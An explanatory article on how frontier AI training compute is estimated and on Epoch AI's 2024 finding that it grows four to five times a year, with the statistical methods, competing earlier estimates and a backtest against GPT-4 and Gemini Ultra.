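# Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year

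## Estimates of training compute before 2024

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, as it processes example data. This arithmetic can be roughly counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train.

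In May 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, recommended summarising the growth in frontier training compute as a factor of four to five each year. Earlier estimates ranged from a doubling every three and a half months to a doubling every two years or more.

Forecasters care about the growth rate of training compute because compute is the easiest input to AI progress to measure and because performance depends on it in a fairly regular way. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which began this line of measurement, pointed out that algorithms and data are hard to track. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) quantified the link between compute and performance by training many language models of different sizes. It found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts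 the next piece of text, falls as a power of compute across eight orders of magnitude. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Some developers publish the total. Where they do not, outsiders reconstruct it, either from the model and its data or from the hardware.

The first method counts operations. For a transformer, the network design behind current language models, the rule of thumb is

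training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 has a simple origin. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. This pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because every layer needs two calculations of roughly forward-pass size: one for its own weights and one for the error signal it hands to the layer before. Two plus four is six.

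For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 174.6×10^9 × 300×10^9 ≈ 3.14×10^23 FLOP

These estimates left out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total. A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, so the formula should count only the active ones. Google's Switch Transformer had 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but used about a quarter of the training compute.

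The second method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the advertised peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the figures for GPT-3: 10,000 V100 chips running for 14.8 days, each with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a measured speed of 24.6 trillion, or about 20% of peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day,

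10,000 × 125×10^12 × 0.197 × 14.8 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1×10^23 FLOP

The match with the first method is limited evidence of this method's accuracy, because OpenAI supplied both the measured speed and the total. An outsider who knew only the chips and the days would have had to guess the utilisation. Assuming 30%, which is common for large language models, gives 4.8×10^23, about 50% above the true figure. The estimate also depends on the number format, since chips run faster at lower precision, and papers do not always report it.

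Epoch AI counts operations when it can, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its database. Estimates based on operations and on hardware tend to agree when both are possible. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that popularised deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), OpenAI got about 4.7×10^17 FLOP from the operations and 5.0×10^17 from the hardware. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch labels its estimates "confident" if they should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 31, each with 90% probability. Its estimate for GPT-4, which had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, is labelled speculative. For models about which even less is known, Epoch sometimes infers compute from test scores.

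### From single estimates to a growth rate

To get a growth rate, analysts plot each model's compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line. They then fit

log10(compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude by which training compute grows each year, so the annual growth factor N is 10^b. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln N. A slope of 0.60 means growth of 4x per year and a doubling every 6.0 months, and a slope of 0.70 means 5x per year and a doubling every 5.2 months. Over ten years, the faster rate produces about nine times as much growth as the slower one.

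Individual estimates can be quite inaccurate without changing the fitted growth rate much. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. Errors that change over time are more harmful, for instance if the developers of the largest models stop publishing and those models drop out of the data. The choice of which models to plot also affects the slope, and it caused much of the disagreement before 2024.

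### OpenAI's estimate and the first doubts

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the 2018 OpenAI post, which covered 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available for an estimate. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in 2017. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, or about 11.5x per year, though the post gives "roughly a factor of 10". The first version gave 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. At the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

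According to OpenAI, training compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Faster chips explained only part of the growth. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law.

Growth of 11.5x per year did not last. Lyzhov (2021), *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compares AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, the largest models of 2017 and 2020, and finds that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute. A model on OpenAI's trend line would by then have needed around 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also concluded that the rate was unsustainable, citing cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty. However, Lyzhov's comparison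 rests on two models, and the earlier one was an extreme case, so a bigger sample was needed to tell whether growth had slowed or the endpoints were unrepresentative.

### Three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the previous best result, or deployment in a notable setting. Citations take years to build up, so selection was partly subjective for systems from 2020 onward. Epoch's 2024 criteria for a "notable model" are much the same, except that meeting any one of them is enough. The compute figures cover only the final training run, not experiments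 or failed attempts.

The researchers excluded a few systems with unusually low compute, then fitted a separate line to each of three groups. The annual growth factors below are calculated from the doubling times.

| Period | Models fitted | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all models | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x |
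| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which means refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. In each round, every estimate was also multiplied by a random number between one half and two to allow for error in the estimates.

The first two rows of the table are fairly reliable. Training compute tracked Moore's law until about 2010 and then doubled roughly every six months. Dating the start of deep learning to 2012 instead barely changes the result. With the large-scale models included, the growth rate for 2010 to 2022 is 4.4x per year.

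The estimate in the third row is less certain. From late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries, and the compute of these models seemed to grow more slowly than that of the rest. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the group by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. (Epoch's 2024 analysis replaced this with a simpler rule, counting models that were among the ten largest when released.) Lower thresholds gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. The small sample matters more, since a second fit, to 19 large-scale models from 2016 on, gave a doubling time of 10.7 months with an interval from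 7.9 to 25.6. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the slowdown might be noise.

Another of their checks, limited to models that used more compute than any before them, gave a similar result. With AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master removed, the compute used by these record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, only slightly slower than the 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. With the two Go systems included, growth after 2016 was slower, so much of the evidence for a slowdown among the largest models came from two game-playing programs from 2017.

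The larger sample also helped to explain OpenAI's result. In the 2022 data, training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing system, in December 2017. This is close to OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. Compute may have followed a single trend that was very fast until 2017 and then slowed. Sevilla and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it ran through regular models at the start of the period and new, much larger ones at the end. This explanation depends on the division between large-scale and regular models, which they said they were not confident in.

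If growth in the training compute of the largest models really had slowed, there were several possible causes. The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had made hardware scarce, splitting one training run across thousands of chips required specialised engineering teams, and budgets were limited. Sevilla and colleagues also mention the possibility that companies had trained larger models and kept them secret, in which case the slowdown would appear only in the published record.

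### Lohn's kinked line

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returned to the question at the end of 2023 with a newer copy of Epoch's data. In *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), he kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. (Epoch's 2024 report describes them as models "within 10%" of the record, which would be a far narrower group.) He compared a single straight line on the logarithmic chart with a line whose slope changes once.

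A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Lohn therefore compared the two using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The kinked line, with slower growth after the bend, beat the straight one by 32 points, and Lohn took a gap of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

A gap this large makes it very unlikely that one constant growth rate describes the models Lohn selected, but it does not show how much growth had slowed. His text does not give a date for the slowdown or a growth rate after it, although Epoch AI places the change at around 2017. His selection rule is also sensitive to outliers, because one exceptionally large system raises the threshold for every later model. The suspected slowdown falls in the same year as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

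Lohn thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems, he estimated that a model costing $10 million to train would succeed on about 64% of attempts, a $100 million model on 74%, and a $1 trillion model on just over 91%. He also noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The longer gaps are weaker evidence, because a company can release models less often and still make each one much larger.

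Forecasts depended heavily on which growth rate was right. If compute grew 2.3x a year for five years from GPT-3 in 2020, the 2022 estimate for large-scale models, the largest model would use about 2×10^25 FLOP. At 4.4x, the estimate for all models, it would use about 5×10^26, roughly 25 times as much. By May 2024 Epoch had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier, and could re-examine whether growth had slowed for the largest models.

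## May 2024: growth among all notable models and among the largest

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) fitted growth rates to the 333 notable models for which Epoch AI had compute estimates. Epoch AI noted that some notable models were missing from its database and others had no compute estimate.

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release because outsiders often don't know when training began, as Sevilla told Filan (2024) in the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. This choice has little effect on the estimated growth rate. If compute grows 4x per year, moving a release date by one month shifts the model by about 12% relative to the trend, which is small compared with the error in most compute estimates. A constant delay between training and release would not change the growth rate. But the trend covers only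 public models, and Sevilla thought the models that companies were testing internally might be two to four times as large.

### All notable models

The training compute of notable models grew 4.1x per year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval: 3.7x to 4.6x), doubling about every 5.9 months. The 2022 estimate was 4.4x per year (95% interval: 3.8x to 5.3x). The two results agree partly because they share twelve of their fourteen years.

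Models released since February 2022, the date of the earlier analysis, provide a more independent test of the trend. Their training compute grew an estimated 4.4x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Compute would double about every 20 months at the low end, roughly the pace before deep learning, and every 3.4 months at the high end, the pace OpenAI reported in 2018. Over the 27 months, the training compute of the typical notable model could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.5 to more than 250. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, and the new data are consistent with that, but also with a sharp slowdown or acceleration.

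The interval is wide because the period is short and because notable models released around the same time differ enormously in training compute. DiT-XL/2, an image generator published in March 2023, took about 6×10^20 FLOP to train, according to the model list in a later Epoch AI analysis. GPT-4 came out two weeks later and took about 35,000 times as much. With so much scatter, adding or removing a few models can change the slope of a line fitted to two years of data.

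That later analysis used 428 notable models, the newest from September 2025. Its results table gives growth of 4.7x per year (4.3x to 5.2x), but its headline figure is 4.4x. Comparisons over time also depend on what counts as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a guide to the database, raises the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 and adds a training cost test. To pass, a model must have cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. This test selects models partly by their compute, the quantity whose growth is being measured.

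### Choosing between curves

A fitted growth rate means little if growth did not follow a straight line on the logarithmic chart. Epoch AI therefore compared four curves:

- a simple exponential, with one growth rate throughout;
- a kinked exponential, whose growth rate changes once;
- a discontinuous exponential, which can also jump up or down at the moment of change;
- a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, so that it heads towards infinity at a finite date.

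For the two curves with a break, Epoch AI tried different break dates and kept the one with the best score. Each side of the break had to contain at least ten models.

The main score was the BIC, which Lohn had also used:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds ln(333), or about 5.8 points, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by at least that much.

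The second check was cross-validation. Epoch AI divided the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine groups, and predicted the compute of the models in the tenth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. A curve that bends to follow noise tends to predict the omitted models badly. Finally, Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples to see how often each curve would have been preferred if the data had been slightly different.

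For notable models, none of the alternatives reliably beat the simple exponential. Its BIC was 1351.9, against 1354.5 for the hyperbolic curve, 1358.1 for the kinked one and 1361.3 for the discontinuous one. The cross-validation errors were almost identical, ranging from 3.24 for the hyperbolic curve to 3.28. If these are squared errors in orders of magnitude, as the spread of the data suggests, a typical prediction was off by a factor of about 60 with any of the curves.

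The bootstrap results were less clear-cut. The kinked curve had a better BIC than the simple one in 42% of samples, and the discontinuous curve did in 46%. A chi-squared test of whether the closer fit could be due to chance also favoured both breaks, with p-values of about 0.01. Those p-values are probably too low, because the break dates were chosen to fit the data.

If the trend had a break, growth sped up after it. The best kinked curve has compute growing 5.6x per year after December 2018, but the interval for that rate runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper limit is so high because some bootstrap samples put the break in late 2023, leaving very few models to determine the slope after it. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration and left the question for later work.

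The reason for such regular growth is not obvious. Sevilla told Filan that the performance of training chips, at a given numerical precision, had improved by about 35% a year. That is 0.13 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 for growth of 4x per year. Longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic also contributed, but rising spending contributed most. Sevilla could only guess why spending rose so smoothly. Developers may prefer to learn from each increase in scale before risking money on the next, and waiting brings better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

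### The ten largest models

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually concern the largest models. Epoch AI's 2024 rule counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when released, so a model that qualified in 2013 stays in the sample even though thousands of later models are bigger. The 2022 rule compared each model's compute with the average for its time.

On the same 2024 data, the running top ten grew 5.3x per year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 4.9x to 5.7x), while the old definition gives 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x). The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of definition matters more here than the statistical uncertainty. Over five years, the faster rate produces about six times as much growth as the slower one.

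Epoch AI preferred the new rule because it was simpler, closer to the intuitive meaning of "frontier", and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. Adding small models to the database doesn't affect the top ten, but under the old rule it changes the threshold for counting as large, because that threshold depends on the average and the spread.

The running top ten has its own bias, however. Only a handful of notable models in the database date from 2010, so an ordinary model could easily enter the top ten. By 2023 there were dozens a year, and only exceptional ones qualified. Some of the 5.3x may therefore reflect a rule that became more selective, rather than growth in what a comparable developer would have trained.

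The choice of ten makes little difference to the fitted rate, which was between 5.15x and 5.44x for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty. A later Epoch AI study of what drives compute growth also found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) keeps the top-ten definition, while an Epoch AI analysis of training times uses the five largest language models. These checks support any running list of roughly this length, but they do not show whether a running list is better than a threshold relative to contemporaries.

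### The slowdown around 2018

A curve with a break fits clearly better than a simple exponential for frontier models, but not for notable models in general. The table shows the results with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go systems from 2017 that had complicated earlier analyses. BIC scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the samples differ.

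| Curve | BIC without the two Go systems | Growth per year (interval) | BIC with them | Growth per year (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 222.4 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 239.3 | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) after January 2018 | 201.4 | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) after January 2018 |
| Discontinuous | 203.2 | 4.8x (3.8 to 6.0) after August 2018 | 195.1 | 4.35x (3.7 to 5.3) after June 2018 |
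| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | no constant rate | 276.1 | no constant rate |

Without the Go systems, the kinked curve beats the simple one by 21 points, and it did better in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI chose it as the best summary. In this curve, growth slowed in about 2018 and has been 4.2x per year since. Cross-validation supports it less strongly, with a prediction error of 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the simple curve and 0.54 for the discontinuous one.

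The data also barely distinguish a kink in the trend from a jump. The BIC scores of the two models differ by less than two points, and Lohn had required a difference of at least five for strong evidence. Yet the kinked model implies recent growth of 4.2x per year and the discontinuous model 4.8x. Both rates fall within the recommended range of 4-5x, and the uncertainty between them is a good reason to quote a range.

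The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in the main text but a 90% interval in the appendix table. The appendix introduction describes all the intervals in its tables as 80%, while the table headings label them 90%. If 80% is correct, the 90% interval for recent frontier growth would be roughly 3.4x to 5.1x instead of 3.6x to 4.9x, which would not change the overall picture.

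### Leaving out AlphaGo

Epoch AI excluded the two Go systems as unrepresentative of modern machine learning. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and most of the compute went into simulating games to produce training data. They were also far larger than anything else at the time, so including them would make growth look faster before 2017 and slower after it.

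The argument about reinforcement learning would also apply to other systems that stayed in the sample. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which also played a video game, both date from 2019 and were among the largest models at the time. The Go systems differed mainly in how far they were above the trend. Removing points for that reason calls for checking how much their removal changes the growth estimate.

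The Go systems matter less than the main text of Epoch AI's 2024 report suggests. That text describes the kinked curve, with recent growth of 3.3x, as the best fit when these systems are included. But the discontinuous curve fits better by six points in the report's own table, and a footnote also identifies it as the better fit. That curve gives 4.35x, close to the 4.2x found without the Go systems. So by the report's own criterion, including them hardly changes the recent growth rate.

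Later figures weaken the case for treating AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers. The model list in the later Epoch AI analysis puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4×10^20. In earlier data, AlphaGo Zero had used about two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3, but the new figure is about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which records changes to the database's documentation, does not mention the change. The new figures may leave out the simulated games, which would account for a large drop. If they correctly measure total training compute, neither system was exceptional, and the evidence for a slowdown that rested on them largely disappears, though the fit without them would still show a slowdown.

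### Why growth may have slowed

Epoch AI offered a "compute overhang" as one possible cause of the slowdown. In the early 2010s, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the computing power already available. Once they saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain, and growth slowed.

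At 30% utilisation, 100 of the V100 chips used for GPT-3 would take about a month to perform 10^22 FLOP. The timing fits only loosely, because no notable model in the later Epoch AI list passes 10^22 FLOP until Nvidia's language model Megatron-LM, published in September 2019, more than a year and a half after the best-fitting break. Google's 2016 translation system had already come close, though, so developers may have felt the limit before anyone crossed it. Epoch AI was not confident in the explanation. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which Sevilla and colleagues had proposed as one cause of the apparent slowdown in their data, came too late to explain a break in 2018.

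### A slowdown, but not a recent one

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI found "strong evidence of a slowdown" at the frontier around 2018 but concluded that growth "has not slowed down in recent years". Frontier compute grew faster than 5.3x per year before about 2018 and about 4.2x per year afterwards, and Epoch AI saw no sign of a further decline up to May 2024. The rate since 2018 is almost the same as the 4.1x for all notable models. It is also well above the 2.3x that the 2022 analysis had found for large-scale models, so the slowdown looked much milder than it had in 2022.

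The evidence that growth has been steady since 2018 is weaker than the evidence that it slowed around then. Each curve allowed at most one break, which would normally fall at the large change around 2018. A smaller change in 2022 or 2023 could easily have gone unnoticed, especially as the data for all notable models since February 2022 are compatible with almost any plausible growth rate.

If the overhang explanation is right, growth before 2018 came from a one-off use of spare computing power. The 5.3x average for the whole period would then overstate what developers could sustain, and the slower figure would be the better basis for a forecast. Epoch AI described recent frontier growth as about 4x per year but recommended 4-5x as the general summary, partly because growth was nearer 5x for language models and individual companies.

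## May 2024: language models, three companies and a check against GPT-4

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x per year between June 2017 and May 2024 (90% interval: 7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice the rate for notable models overall. Epoch AI chose June 2017 as the starting point because Google researchers introduced the transformer that month and the database held only 21 compute estimates for earlier notable language models.

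At 9.5x per year, compute would grow almost 80,000-fold in five years. Epoch AI did not expect the largest models to keep growing that fast. It thought language models had grown so quickly because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field as they became popular, and that this catch-up growth ended once they were the largest models of any kind.

### How language models caught up

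The model list in the later Epoch AI analysis shows how quickly language models caught up with the largest models. In June 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8×10^19 FLOP, about one five-hundredth as much as the largest model at the time, the image-recognition network ResNeXt-101. By February 2019, GPT-2 had reached more than a fifth of ResNeXt-101's compute. In January 2020, Google's chatbot Meena matched AlphaStar, then the largest model on the list, at 1.1×10^23 FLOP. Four months later, GPT-3 used nearly three times as much.

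To look for a slowdown, Epoch AI fitted its curves to the running top ten language models. A simple exponential gives growth of 10x per year, but the curves with a break fit better by about 15 BIC points, and each did better in 98% of bootstrap samples. The kinked curve bends in June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), just after GPT-3 came out. After the bend, compute grows 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x).

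Among all notable language models, the simple exponential still scored best, so the evidence for a slowdown comes only from the largest ones. One likely reason is that small models were disappearing from the sample. In an Epoch AI comparison of language and vision models, about half of the language models from 2018 used less than 10^18 FLOP, and many came from universities. The smallest from 2024 used 9×10^22 FLOP. Part of the 9.5x growth therefore reflects a change in which models counted as notable.

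The starting date matters too. Google's 2016 translation system, which Epoch AI classes as a language model, used about 900 times as much compute as the first transformer. According to the same comparison, the largest language and vision models used similar amounts of compute before 2020. So the idea of catching up from a low start describes transformers better than it describes language models as a whole.

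Vision models fell behind in training compute after 2020, and nearly all of the largest models since then have been language models or multimodal systems, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, that also handle images. The top ten language models are now largely the same as the top ten models of any kind. The 5.0x growth rate for language models therefore does not independently support the 4.2x that Epoch AI found at the frontier after growth there slowed in 2018.

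The 5.0x figure also assumes that the trend changed slope without a jump. Allowing a jump as well gives 6.7x per year after June 2020 (3.5x to 9.3x), because the fitted curve can drop to a lower level and then climb more steeply. There was a lull after GPT-3. Google's GShard and mT5, released later in 2020, used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute or less, and no model on Epoch AI's list exceeded GPT-3 until Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, in August 2021.

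The two curves fit about equally well, with BIC scores only 0.6 points apart, but five years of growth at 6.7x per year would multiply compute about four times as much as growth at 5.0x. Epoch AI chose 5x but accepted that the evidence was consistent with growth of up to 7x. Its later figures are closer to the lower rate. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives 5x per year since 2020 for the five largest language models, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

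### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Training compute at the frontier could grow faster than it does at any one company if richer developers kept overtaking the leaders. As a check, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three leading companies. For each company, it used the models that had at some point been among the ten largest the company had released.

| Company | Period | Growth per year (interval) |
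|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5x to 10.2x) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x (3.8x to 6.1x) |
| Meta AI | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x (4.8x to 10.1x) |

Epoch AI had to use some judgement in assigning models to companies. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Epoch AI included both laboratories' earlier models, along with others from Google and Google Research, so the trend describes Google as a whole, including years when its two main AI laboratories worked separately. Meta's total likewise includes models from Facebook and Facebook AI Research.

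Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI leaves out a small model from the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm. The paper appeared before OpenAI was officially founded and was meant to demonstrate the algorithm. The model used about a millionth of the compute of OpenAI's first system in the sample, a program from August 2017 that played the video game Dota 2, so including it would have made OpenAI's compute growth look much faster.

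Epoch AI omitted Anthropic because it was newer and had released too few models to show a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x per year in November 2026, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Those rates are not directly comparable with the FLOP growth rates in the table, because the spending also covers running models for customers, and a dollar buys more computation each year.

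#### Whether the companies differ

The intervals are too wide to rank the companies. Any rate from 4.8x to 6.1x lies inside all three. The largest gap in the table, between Meta and Google DeepMind, is at most about 1.4 standard errors on a logarithmic scale and could easily be due to chance. The 90% intervals may also be wider than those given, since Epoch AI labels Meta's interval as 80% in its summary table but 90% in the main text.

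If Meta did grow faster, it may have been catching up. In mid-2017 Google's largest model on the later list had used more than 100 times as much compute as Meta's largest. By May 2024 Google's largest, Gemini Ultra, had used about six times as much as Meta's largest, Llama 3-70B. The trends also cover different periods, and one that starts in 2012 includes more of the fast growth before 2018 than one that starts in 2017.

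Companies are still hard to compare, even with newer data. When Epoch AI estimated the total computing capacity each developer was using at the end of 2025, its intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind still overlapped substantially, partly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

#### The GPT series and Gemini Ultra

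OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone give a much faster rate of 10.9x per year, but there were only five of them, and the interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI thought a trend that slowed over time would fit them better. On the later list's figures, compute grew about 160-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70-fold, or 4.5x per year, in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The choice of starting point explains much of the difference from OpenAI's overall 5.3x. The company's full sample begins with the Dota 2 program, which came out ten months before GPT-1 but used more than 30 times as much compute. A trend that starts with GPT-1 includes all the growth from language models catching up. Epoch AI considered the full sample more representative of how OpenAI had scaled.

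The opposite concern was that a long-run average might hide a recent acceleration, because Gemini Ultra used about seven times as much compute as PaLM 2, which Google had released only seven months earlier. But compute grew 20-fold in the 20 months between the original PaLM, released in April 2022, and Gemini Ultra. That is about 6x per year, which is near the top of Google's interval but still inside it.

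Epoch AI found no decisive evidence of an acceleration and kept the simple exponential. A curve with a jump beat it by 34 BIC points but had a slightly higher cross-validation error, 1.50 against 1.37. The direction of any change also depended on the curve, with later growth of 3.5x per year if the trend could only bend and 5.2x if it could jump.

This was a weak test of whether growth accelerated with Gemini Ultra. Both best-fitting breaks fell in January 2018, almost six years before the model's release. The method required at least ten models on each side of a break, so it could not have detected an acceleration that began with Gemini Ultra.

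### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

As a final check, Epoch AI asked whether growth of 4-5x per year would have predicted the largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP in late May 2020, and applied

predicted compute = 3×10^23 × N^t

where N is the annual growth factor and t is the number of years since GPT-3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 2.8 years later:

3×10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5×10^25 FLOP

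3×10^23 × 5^2.8 ≈ 2.7×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, which is between the two predictions. Gemini Ultra was released in December 2023, about 3.5 years after GPT-3. Growth of 4x and 5x per year from GPT-3 would give 3.8×10^25 and 8.4×10^25 FLOP, and the estimate of 5×10^25 is again between them. These estimates imply that training compute grew 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.3x per year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

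The agreement is less exact than it looks because the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra is uncertain. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels both estimates "low-precision". The Gemini Ultra estimate combines hardware details with a guess based on the model's test scores. If the GPT-4 estimate were off by a factor of three in either direction, the implied growth rate would be 3.0x or 6.6x a year.

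The record-setting models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also did not follow the line closely. At 4x per year, the largest model would have used 2.0×10^24 FLOP in October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, but that model used less than half as much. PaLM, six months later, used about two-thirds of the compute on the line for that date. Growth after GPT-3 was slow at first, then sped up enough for GPT-4 to return to the line.

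### Data from before GPT-3

A more basic objection is that the check is circular. Epoch AI fitted its growth rates to data through May 2024 that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the rates should come close to predicting those models' compute. The two models can have had little direct effect on the trend for all notable models, because they are only two of 333. But Epoch AI also settled on 4-5x a year after seeing how much compute the largest models had used, which a forecaster in 2020 could not have known.

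Epoch AI's reply was to refit the trends using only models released up to June 2020. Notable models then give 3.2x per year (2.7x to 3.8x) and frontier models 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x). These rates imply a much wider range:

| Growth per year | Prediction for March 2023 (FLOP) | Prediction for December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x, notable models to June 2020 | 7.8×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 |
| 4x | 1.5×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 |
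| 5x | 2.7×10^25 | 8.4×10^25 |
| 6.9x, frontier models to June 2020 | 6.7×10^25 | 2.6×10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual model | 2×10^25 (GPT-4) | 5×10^25 (Gemini Ultra) |

For March 2023, the highest prediction from the older data is almost nine times the lowest, while growth rates of 4x and 5x a year give predictions that differ by less than a factor of two. Using the outer ends of the two intervals, 2.7x and 8.0x, widens the range of predictions to about 5×10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall within it, as Epoch AI pointed out, but so would models trained with several times more or less compute.

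Someone forecasting the training compute of the largest model would probably have used the frontier rate. That would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of more than three and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of five. The frontier data up to June 2020 included the fast growth before 2018, and there had been little time for a slowdown to appear.

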